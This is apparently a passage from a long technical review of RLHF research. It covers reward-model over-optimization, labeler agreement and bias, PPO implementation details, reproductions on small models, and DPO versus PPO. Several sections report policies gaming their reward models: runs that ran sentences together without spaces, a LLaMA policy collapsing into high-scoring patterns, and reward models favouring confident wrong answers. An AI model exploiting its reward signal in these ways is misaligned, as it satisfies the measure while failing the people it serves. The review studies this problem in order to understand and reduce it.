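With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is 1.79. Lowering b by an eighth, to 0.35, raises the peak by a quarter, to 2.24. The policy can also move further before quality starts to fall.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on new comparisons would be equally hard to over-optimize, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a team can make up for a small reward model with more labels, as long as the loss keeps falling.

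Getting the benefit of more labels requires collecting new ones. Reward models in these experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. One possible reason was that so few comparisons provide too few training steps, so the researchers compared three ways of training. A reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Loss on new comparisons |
|---|---|
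| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

The runs in the second and third rows used the same number of training steps, but only the third did much better than guessing. The minimum therefore applies to the number of different comparisons, not the number of training steps.

It doesn't explain what happened in 2019, because the summarization project had 30 times that many. Even the style tasks, which are easier, had 5,000 choices, and Ziegler and colleagues found that results got worse only below that number.

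Reward models also needed a minimum size to work. Gao and colleagues trained two with fewer than 3 million parameters. Both did little better than chance, and the researchers left them out of their analysis. This is the clearest sign of a threshold in any of the reward-model experiments, but the 2019 reward model was already more than 250 times larger than either of them.

Labels may also help more if researchers collect them in several rounds. If they divide the policy's total movement d into k equal parts and retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons before each part, the same formula predicts that the true reward increases by b × d × log k. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, one round gives a true reward of 1.8 and four rounds give 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so the size of the gain is not reliable.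 Bai and colleagues also found an improvement when they updated their reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants, and a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data gave evidence that the fresh data had helped.

A larger policy did not seem to need a larger reward model, though Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level. It did not over-optimize more, and its true reward peaked after it had moved almost the same distance from its starting point.

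### How often labelers agreed

Labels can also improve without becoming more numerous. The usual check on their quality is labeler agreement, which the projects measured in different ways.

| Project | Judgment | Expected by chance | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, happy continuations | Best of four | 25% | 44% | 62% | 38% |
| 2019, Reddit summaries | Best of four | 25% | 38% | 61% | 46% |
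| 2020, Reddit summaries | Better of two | 50% | 77% | 73% | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Ranking | About 50% | Not reported | Not reported | 73% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Better of two | 50% | 63% | Not reported | Not reported |

The 2019 figures come from an appendix table in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix gives those figures for pairs of labelers. Either way, labelers and researchers agreed on between 38% and 46% of the choices.

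The agreement rates from 2019 and 2020 can't be compared directly, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when there are four options and 50% of the time when there are two. A rough correction is to calculate how far the labelers got from chance to perfect agreement. For the 2019 rates, 38% becomes (38 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 17%, and 46% becomes 28%. The 2020 rate of 77% becomes (77 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 54%. The correction is only rough because four summaries often include two good ones that are hard to separate.

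The researchers' agreement with each other is a better standard, because they faced the same difficulty as the labelers. After the same correction, two researchers covered 48% of the distance on the 2019 summaries and 46% in 2020, so the two tasks seem to have been about equally hard for them. In 2019 the labelers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other, but in 2020 they agreed at least as often. This is good evidence that the labeling improved, regardless of any change in the models.

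How often people agree depends on the outputs they compare as well as on who they are. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the human reference, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so many of their disagreements were not matters of taste. The 77% figure comes from a subset in which the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model generated all the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time over the whole training set.

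Better policies can make labeling harder. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem in their reward models, which were less accurate when both replies were good. Weak models can also make labeling harder. Ziegler and colleagues had difficulty choosing among summaries with different faults. Labels are probably most consistent when one output is clearly better than the other.

### Careful management and a lighter alternative

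In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues not only paid labelers by the hour and gave them a chat room, but also trained and screened them. They first hired a few labelers and discussed disagreements with them, then wrote instructions for everyone else. New recruits came from the freelancing site Upwork and from two labeling companies. During paid training, recruits saw right after some comparisons which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

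The researchers continued to monitor labelers after that. Labelers gave each judgment on a nine-point scale that recorded their confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with the rest and show labelers where they had differed. The researchers also occasionally relabeled some comparisons themselves.

Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labels from people with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Labels given with low confidence were less useful, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. Managing the labelers may therefore have helped mainly by changing how everyone judged, and less by identifying bad labels to discard. However, these labelers had already passed a test and the weakest had been dismissed, so the result doesn't mean that all labels are worth keeping.

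To choose labelers for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on rankings and on flagging sensitive text, and whose answers to delicate prompts scored at least 6 out of 7 on average. They didn't apply these cutoffs strictly. They also hired a second group of labelers from the same sources without screening, to see whether the models would please people who had not supplied the training data.

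The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened ones 72.6%. So screening didn't make the group more consistent, although it was partly meant to find people who would notice harmful text. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of labelers in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what they learned therefore applied across labelers, and InstructGPT's success probably didn't depend on the particular people who passed the screening test.

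Anthropic screened and instructed its workers less strictly. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the models would also be good judges of the replies. They checked samples of the workers' writing but did not select workers by how well their labels agreed. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the combined judgment of many workers would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

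Bai and colleagues later measured agreement on about 320 comparisons and found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which they call poor. The training still worked, and crowdworkers even preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn against concluding much from that preference.

Anthropic's success suggests that the painstaking labeling of 2020 wasn't essential, though the company was still selective about its labelers. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic invited only people in the United States with the site's "master" qualification, after finding lower quality in the wider pool. At first, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these people's conversations, kept the good ones, talked with them in a shared channel and banned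 a few others. The sample of 320 may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Anthropic also had about 160,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as OpenAI had in 2020, and its largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, almost eight times as many as OpenAI's larger one. Its experience shows that a project with large models and plenty of data can succeed without high agreement, but not that a project with the models of 2019 could have done so.

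### Random error and shared bias

Whether low agreement is harmful depends on its cause. Suppose one output is better than another and each labeler, independently, picks it with probability a. Out of N labels, the better output leads by about N(2a − 1) votes on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by roughly the square root of N. The ratio of the lead to the chance variation is therefore about (2a − 1)√N. To keep that ratio the same with less accurate labelers, N has to grow in proportion to

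1 / (2a − 1)²

With 100 labels that are 77% accurate, the better output leads by 54 votes, about 5.4 times the chance variation of 10. With labels that are 63% accurate, it takes about 430 to reach the same ratio. So if agreement with researchers is a fair measure of accuracy, it would take about 4.3 times as many labels of Anthropic's apparent quality to provide as much information as those of 2020. The less accurate labels are still useful, however. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, a 4.3-fold difference in data changes reward-model accuracy by only about 2.3 points.

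The same formula explains why the researchers mostly had each comparison labeled only once. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By the formula, this makes each comparison about 1.5 times as informative, but it costs three times as much. Labeling three different comparisons once each gives more information for the same money.

More labels don't correct a bias that most labelers share, and they make the reward model more reliably favor the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer the worse of two summaries because it is longer. With nine labels, the better summary still wins the vote 27% of the time, but with 99 labels it wins only about 2% of the time. A larger reward model doesn't help either, because it is trained to predict what labelers choose. If labelers like copied sentences, as they did in 2019, a more capable reward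 model will learn that preference more accurately.

Agreement rates can help distinguish random error from bias. If labelers make only random mistakes, they should agree with an equally reliable researcher as often as they agree with each other. If they share a bias that researchers don't have, they should agree with each other more often. In 2020 the two rates were almost the same, at 72% and 73% over the training data.

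The effect of voting is also consistent with random error. If every labeler is right equally often and any two agree 72% of the time, each must be right about 83% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. The majority of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher as reliable as one labeler 78% of the time, close to the actual figure of 77%. This simple model ignores that some comparisons are harder than others, but the close match makes it unlikely that labelers shared a large bias that researchers did not.

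For the Reddit summaries of 2019, the appendix to the paper by Ziegler and colleagues reports that labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with researchers 38% of the time, as one would expect if labelers shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. For happy continuations, where the training worked well, labelers instead agreed with researchers slightly more often than with each other. The samples were small, so chance could explain either difference, and the conflicting figures in the main text add doubt. But the pattern matches what Ziegler and colleagues concluded from the summaries themselves.

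Anthropic's labels seem to have contained a good deal of random error. Its largest reward model was trained only to predict the workers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This can happen if the workers' random mistakes partly cancel out in training, so that the model learns the standard that workers and researchers share.

The labels contained biases too. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with broken web addresses, which they could have caught with a single click. Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on pairs of answers written by researchers. In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a confident explanation with wrong numbers far above an admission of ignorance. The researchers' text was unlike anything in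 the model's training data, which may partly explain the result, but labels from workers who rarely check facts would also train a model to favor confident errors.

Even the careful labeling of 2020 left the reward model with a stronger preference for longer summaries than people had. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries by making small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people, at 84.1%. This average concealed a larger gap on edits that made the summary shorter, where the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

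Training pushes a policy toward whatever raises the score, so a consistent bias of this kind does more harm than the same number of scattered errors. Gao and colleagues can't measure that harm in their experiments, because they treat the large reward model's scores as the truth. They point out that a mismatch between labels and what people want is a separate source of over-optimization.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

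Some researchers have tested the effect of random error by corrupting labels. Szep and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which reward models tolerated noise in up to 30% of the labels. The arithmetic makes this result less remarkable. Reversing 30% of labels at random multiplies the quantity 2a − 1 by 0.4, which makes the data about as informative as a sixth as many clean labels. At the 2020 rate of accuracy gained from more data, losing five-sixths of the data lowers accuracy by about 3 points. A project with tens of thousands of comparisons could tolerate that loss, but one close to the minimum of 2,000 could not.

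DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, may be more sensitive to noisy labels. Szep and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such training rarely reverses a model's ranking of two outputs, as Chen and colleagues (2024) found. Szep and colleagues also report that KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a related method that learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of comparisons, does better than DPO on noisy data. If they are right, the choice of algorithm affects how much careful labeling helps.

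The survey also concludes that between 1,000 and 10,000 varied, well-labeled examples can be worth more than tens or hundreds of thousands of poor ones. That seems to contradict the 2020 finding that removing doubtful labels did not help, probably partly because the survey combines different kinds of data. Some of its evidence, including Zhou and colleagues (2023), concerns example answers for supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates bad examples directly. In comparison data, correct labels can outweigh a wrong one.

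Random corruption is also the least harmful kind of bad labeling. The 2019 labelers who rewarded copying made a systematic error, so a test that reproduced it would have to reverse labels in a consistent direction, for example by always favoring the summary with more copied sentences.

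## Reproducing and retuning PPO on small models

Even with good labels and a good reward model, reinforcement learning can produce a bad policy. PPO has dozens of settings, and OpenAI's researchers had years before 2022 to learn which ones matter. If poor settings held back the 2019 model, RLHF with today's settings should work on models of about its size. Outsiders can test this because OpenAI released its code from 2019 and 2020, along with the comparisons of Reddit summaries.

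### How one setting can ruin a run

The reward model scores only finished outputs, so PPO must estimate how much credit each token deserves. It compares what happened after a token with what the value function predicted, and a parameter called λ controls how much the estimate relies on those predictions. When λ is 1, the final score counts in full for every token. At the usual value of 0.95, the score's direct contribution to a token's estimate shrinks by 5% for every token in between. About 9% remains after 48 tokens, the maximum length of a summary in the 2020 project. Almost nothing remains after 1,000 tokens, so the training of early tokens depends almost entirely on the value function.

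The value function's first predictions can be badly wrong. Stiennon and colleagues started their separate value network as a copy of the reward model, which also produces scores. Reward-model training uses only the score at the end of the text, so the scores along the way mean little. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a finished summary at 0.65 and its first few words at between about −4 and −7. A value function copied from this model starts out predicting, partway through almost every summary, that the outcome will be bad.

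Starting the value function from the reward model does little harm for short outputs. Huang and colleagues kept this 2020 arrangement, and Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, got similar results when they started from the supervised model instead. But *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that copying the reward model and setting λ to 0.95 made PPO fail on long reasoning tasks. Performance fell from the start of training, and the answers got much shorter. One remedy is to train the value function before PPO begins. Zheng and colleagues recommend this, and *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) bases its method on it, which made training more stable.

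A policy also has to learn to stop by producing an end-of-text token, which its training examples contain. Programmers often use the same token to pad short examples to a common length. The training code ignores padding, so it then ignores the real endings too, and the model may never learn to stop. The reward model gives no meaningful score to an unfinished summary, so Huang and colleagues assigned these summaries a fixed score of −1, as they believe OpenAI did.

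A score of −1 discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher. Training the reward model fixes only the differences between scores, so an equally accurate model could give typical summaries a score of −5. The policy would then do best by never finishing. OpenAI avoided this by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The spread of the scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty.

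Batch size and learning rate determine how much noise gets into each update. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, found that they needed at least 128 outputs per update, and they used a learning rate about a tenth of the one for supervised fine-tuning. Averaging over 128 independent outputs reduces random error to about an eleventh of that of a single output, while averaging over 16 reduces it only to a quarter.

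### Rebuilding the 2019 code

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to rewrite OpenAI's 2019 code with newer software. On the two style tasks, the new version's learning curves matched the original's almost exactly, which shows that the 2019 success with style could be reproduced. The curves matched even though some of OpenAI's data had been lost and the team had to replace it with similar text.

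The match took a lot of care because some differences were hard to find. One was in Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's parameters. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant that keeps the result from getting too large. In PyTorch, the newer software, this constant is effectively smaller early in training, about 32 times smaller on the first step at the usual settings. In the first two passes of training, the largest increase in any token's probability was 81% with PyTorch's Adam and 23% with the original.

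PyTorch's version of Adam hurt the larger model more. The smallest GPT-2 performed about the same with either version. With the largest GPT-2, about twice the size of the 2019 model, PyTorch's version caused sudden jumps in KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run against a target of 6. A researcher who didn't know the cause might have concluded that RLHF works better on small models.

Hugging Face also ran OpenAI's original summarization code but decided not to reproduce the summarization work, because training was "time-consuming and brittle". A run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 at the price of the only suitable cloud machines. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted and didn't learn the selective copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described. Since the rebuilt code leaves out summarization, it can't show whether better settings would have fixed the 2019 summarizers.

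### Two of the four smallest summarizers failed

Huang and colleagues had more success reproducing the 2020 summarization project. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, at sizes of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size with four random seeds. They used the same learning rate for every stage and size, while OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. They then used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written reference summaries.

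The judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Models at the two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Longer summaries won more often, but the RLHF models still beat the supervised ones when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

At 1 billion parameters, two of the four policies over-optimized. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. PPO had worked in the narrow sense of maximizing reward, since these two runs earned more than the others even after the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model must have given this text very high scores.

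The reward models offer a partial explanation:

| Reward model | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Reward model accuracy rose by about 2.2 points per doubling in size, close to the 1.8 that Stiennon and colleagues had measured. Agreement with GPT-3.5 changed far more with size. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, which is odd because it agreed with people 63% of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries, so the judge's preferences differed from the smallest reward model's from the start, though any reasonable judge would dislike text without spaces.

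A capability threshold is not the most likely cause of the two failures. All four of the smallest reward models had almost the same accuracy, yet only two of the policies failed. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy had also succeeded with a reward model its own size, after the researchers tuned the learning rates and picked the best of several reward models. OpenAI's base model may have been better than Pythia, but tuning or luck could also explain the difference. Small models probably leave less room for error, which would make careful engineering more valuable for them.

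Because Huang and colleagues reused the 2020 labels, labeling can't explain the differences they found between model sizes, and their results don't show whether a project with the hasty 2019 labels could have succeeded. Unlike the 2019 team, they also knew from the start that the method worked and had OpenAI's code to check against. A successful reproduction shows that a model is capable enough for a known recipe, but it reveals little about how hard the recipe was to find.

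### A capable model that collapsed anyway

Zheng and colleagues worked with 7-billion-parameter models based on LLaMA, Meta's open model of 2023. These had nine times as many parameters as the 2019 model and were far better trained, but standard PPO still failed. The reward rose and the training loss looked normal, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the answers correspondingly higher. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored highly, and its answers had become longer and more predictable.

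The researchers tested PPO's settings one by one. Rescaling the rewards and cutting off extreme values postponed the collapse, but some of these runs still showed signs of collapse as training continued. A per-token KL penalty of 0.05 kept training stable for longer. Anthropic had used a penalty of 0.001 and found it made little difference, so the right value evidently depends on the rest of the set-up. The final recipe, PPO-max, remained stable for 10,000 steps.

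On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, labelers preferred PPO-max's answer 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5%, with the rest ties. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. RLHF had failed on the same model until the training was changed, so a capable base model was not enough to make it work.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model's quality. After 200 training steps, a reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version. A team could therefore meet an accuracy target and still have a reward model that its policy easily exploits.

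### Small policies with a large reward model

Havrilla and colleagues built *trlX*, software for RLHF, and tested it on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies. They trained policies of 160 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters, the smallest of which was far smaller than the 2019 model. Human judges compared each policy with a supervised model of the same size and preferred the RLHF policy at least 60% of the time at every size.

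This is strong evidence against a threshold in policy size near that of the 2019 model, since the smallest policy was only about a fifth as large and human feedback still improved it by the judges' standard. The improvement didn't necessarily make it a good assistant, since it answered only about 1% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, both before and after training.

All the policies were trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, however, so the smallest had a reward model almost 40 times its size. Havrilla and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for different sizes and stopped training early to prevent over-optimization. They also trained only some of each model's layers, which they found made training more stable. Their success with a small policy and the failures of Huang and colleagues with small reward models fit Anthropic's experiments, in which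 small policies did poorly when their reward models were equally small.

The *trlX* experiments did find a size threshold for skipping supervised fine-tuning. When Havrilla and colleagues applied PPO directly to the base model, only the two largest policies learned to increase their reward. The main summarization models of 2019 also started from an untuned base model, with 774 million parameters. If summarization resembles dialogue, that model was too small to skip supervised fine-tuning, but including the step might have made up for its size. Ability can't always replace supervised fine-tuning, because Zheng and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model needed it.

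Supervised fine-tuning also reduced the 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 56% to 40%. PPO then raised it to 41%. The version trained with PPO alone scored 61%. An alignment tax measured after both stages may therefore come mostly from supervised fine-tuning, which is another reason not to treat the tax as a sign that a model is too weak for reinforcement learning.

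### What good pretraining makes unnecessary

If the base model is good enough, much of PPO may be unnecessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared it with REINFORCE, a much older algorithm. REINFORCE treats the whole output as one choice and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(R(x,y) − b) × gradient of log π(y|x)

where R is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The gradient is the direction that makes the output more probable, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. An output that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. This needs no value function and no limit on the size of each update.

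A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each output against a baseline, the average reward of the others. If four outputs earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and counts as 4 points better than expected. The first has a baseline of 3.67 and counts as 2.67 points worse.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the reference summaries or the replies people had preferred.

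| Share of comparisons won | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with an average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four outputs per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Their explanation is that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start out behaving randomly, as a simulated robot does. Schulman and colleagues' robot tests showed that large updates based on noisy rewards can ruin such a policy. A pretrained language model already gives most of the probability to a few reasonable tokens, so its updates are less erratic. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, PPO's limit on update size took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. Setting λ to 1, which makes the least use of the value function's predictions, worked best.

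By this measure, even GPT-2 may have been a good enough starting point. When Hugging Face ran OpenAI's original code on a style task, the limit took effect only about 0.5% of the time in the first two passes. That was early in training on an easy task, so it is weak evidence about summarization.

Good pretraining can therefore make up for a less careful algorithm, and a weaker model might have needed a more careful one. Ahmadian and colleagues note that earlier failures of REINFORCE on language mostly involved networks with random or weak initializations. Christiano's 2017 LSTM prototype may have had the same problem. But pretraining doesn't stop a policy from exploiting its reward model, as the collapse of the LLaMA-based policy shows. Ahmadian and colleagues kept the KL penalty and didn't study over-optimization.

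Their dialogue results also resemble the ideal experiment, which would test two models at two levels of engineering. Replacing Pythia with the better-trained Llama added 3 points under PPO and 20 under RLOO. Replacing PPO with RLOO added 15 points for Pythia and 32 for Llama. RLOO thus helped Llama more, as would be expected if ability and engineering reinforced each other.

That comparison has weaknesses, though. PPO's replies on the dialogue task averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO, which suggests a problem with the PPO runs that better tuning might have fixed. The win rates measure the quality of the final model, not its improvement over the supervised one. Both base models were also far more capable than GPT-2, so the results can't show how either algorithm would perform near a possible threshold.

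### PPO below half a billion parameters

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) investigated why PPO has a reputation for failing on very small models. They trained five models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on each of three kinds of text (children's stories, news and Wikipedia articles), for 15 combinations.

The researchers found three causes, two of which were software faults. They trained small sets of added parameters, called adapters, and froze the original ones. Some standard software silently froze the adapters too. The program still produced text and calculated a loss, but the policy never changed. To anyone who didn't check, this would look exactly like a model too weak to benefit from RLHF.

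The other fault was a number format with too little precision. PPO compares a token's new probability with its old one, and rounding errors made some of these ratios exceed a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. A more precise format fixed this. The third cause was the familiar collapse into incoherent text that the reward model scores highly. Haque and colleagues limited extreme rewards, skipped updates that would change the policy too much, and restored the last good parameters when a calculation failed. With these changes, training was stable in all 15 combinations.

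PPO didn't always improve the model. Haque and colleagues propose that it helps when the supervised model is already fluent and the reward model can distinguish good text from bad. They measure fluency by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and suggest it should be below 20. On news text, SmolLM2, a recent model with 135 million parameters, meets this condition with a perplexity of 18.8. The older Pythia model is larger, at 160 million parameters, but misses the cutoff with a perplexity of 29.4.

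This is a kind of capability threshold, though a low one that better pretraining can meet without more parameters. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the two model families tokenize text differently, which makes their perplexities hard to compare, and because 15 combinations are a small sample for estimating it.

The feedback was also artificial. Haque and colleagues made the worse text in each pair by cutting a passage short, shuffling its sentences or taking text from a different example. Spotting these flaws is much easier than judging which of two fluent summaries misstates who did what, so a model that passes this test could still be too weak to learn to summarize accurately from human feedback.

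## Direct preference optimization on small models

If the difficulty of PPO held early RLHF back, a simpler way of learning from comparisons, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), might have worked on the models of the time. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalized reward that PPO maximizes. They also tried it on a GPT-2 model of the size that Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019.

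### How the reward model drops out

The derivation starts with the policy that PPO would reach if it worked perfectly. For a reward r, a starting model ρ and a penalty strength β, that policy is

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) over every possible output y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model has far too many possible outputs to calculate this sum, so the formula can't be used directly to build the policy.

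Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is high when the best policy makes an output much more probable than the starting model did. The second term still contains the impossible sum, but it depends only on the prompt. The loss for training a reward model is −log σ of the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores include β log Z(x), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Replacing π\* with the policy in training, π, leaves the DPO loss:

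loss = −log σ( β log( π(better|x) / ρ(better|x) ) − β log( π(worse|x) / ρ(worse|x) ) )

The policy and the reference model can compute every probability in this formula. Minimizing the loss is like fitting a reward model to the comparisons, except that the reward of an output is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

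The equation for r also confirms that π\* is the best policy. Substituting it into the average penalized reward of any policy π gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π and π\* are the same.

### One update with numbers

Suppose a toy policy has three outputs, A, B and C, with one adjustable number for each. The probability of an output is proportional to e raised to its number. A labeler prefers A to B, and C has not been compared with either. Before training, π equals ρ, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693.

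One step of gradient descent raises A's number and lowers B's, each by

learning rate × β × σ( implicit reward of B − implicit reward of A )

The σ term is the probability of the wrong choice under the policy's implicit rewards, and it starts at 0.5. With β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 10, which is suitable only for a toy example, each number moves by 0.5.

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not compared) |
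|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| After one update | 32.6% | 18.0% | 49.4% |

The loss falls to 0.644. The σ term falls to 0.475, so the next step on this pair will be slightly smaller. If B's implicit reward were 2 points higher than A's, the term would be 0.88, and if it were 2 points lower, the term would be 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of preferred summaries and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting, and the resulting model produced summaries that were mostly the word "when".

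### The first experiments

In the smallest experiment, GPT-2 with 774 million parameters learned to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier made the comparisons, six for each of 25,000 openings, so the researchers could measure the true reward. At every KL divergence from the starting model, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods maximize the same quantity, so PPO must have fallen short of the best policy this model could reach. But PPO had already taught a GPT-2 of this size to write cheerfully in 2019, so DPO improved on a method that already worked at this scale.

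Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, and the PPO model's 57% of the time. People preferred the DPO model's summaries to the PPO model's 58% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries gave no significant improvement, so the contrast with the rejected ones seems to have mattered. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, the DPO model's summaries were preferred to the references in 36% of comparisons, and the PPO model's in 26%.

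The third experiment used Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's replies to those crowdworkers had chosen in the data. To match the DPO model, the researchers had to sample 128 replies to each request from a supervised model and pick the one a reward model scored highest.

These results are better evidence that DPO works than that PPO is worse. The PPO model in the dialogue experiment was a publicly available one, and the researchers found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat plain Pythia. On the Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues' best PPO model later beat the references far more than 57% of the time. They used a different base model and judge, but their result suggests that PPO had room for improvement.

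### PPO with better settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO more carefully and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Both methods did much better than the supervised model. PPO won 58% of its matchups against that model and lost 13%, while DPO won 53% and lost 16%. On this task, DPO provided most of the benefit with a much simpler training setup.

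DPO did far worse in an experiment on safety, at least at first. The supervised model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO only to 55.4%. Xu and colleagues suspected that the comparisons contained text too different from what the policy would write, and they changed the data:

| Training, all on the same 7-billion-parameter model | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% |
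| First imitating safe answers from the comparison data | 71.8% |
| Also removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% |
| Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe | 95.8% |
| Instead using fresh answers from the policy, over four rounds | 99.9% |

A team that stopped after the first row could easily have concluded that the model was too weak for DPO. In the last row, the policy has to write new answers and a reward model has to label them, which is some of the work DPO was meant to avoid. The resulting model was still less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

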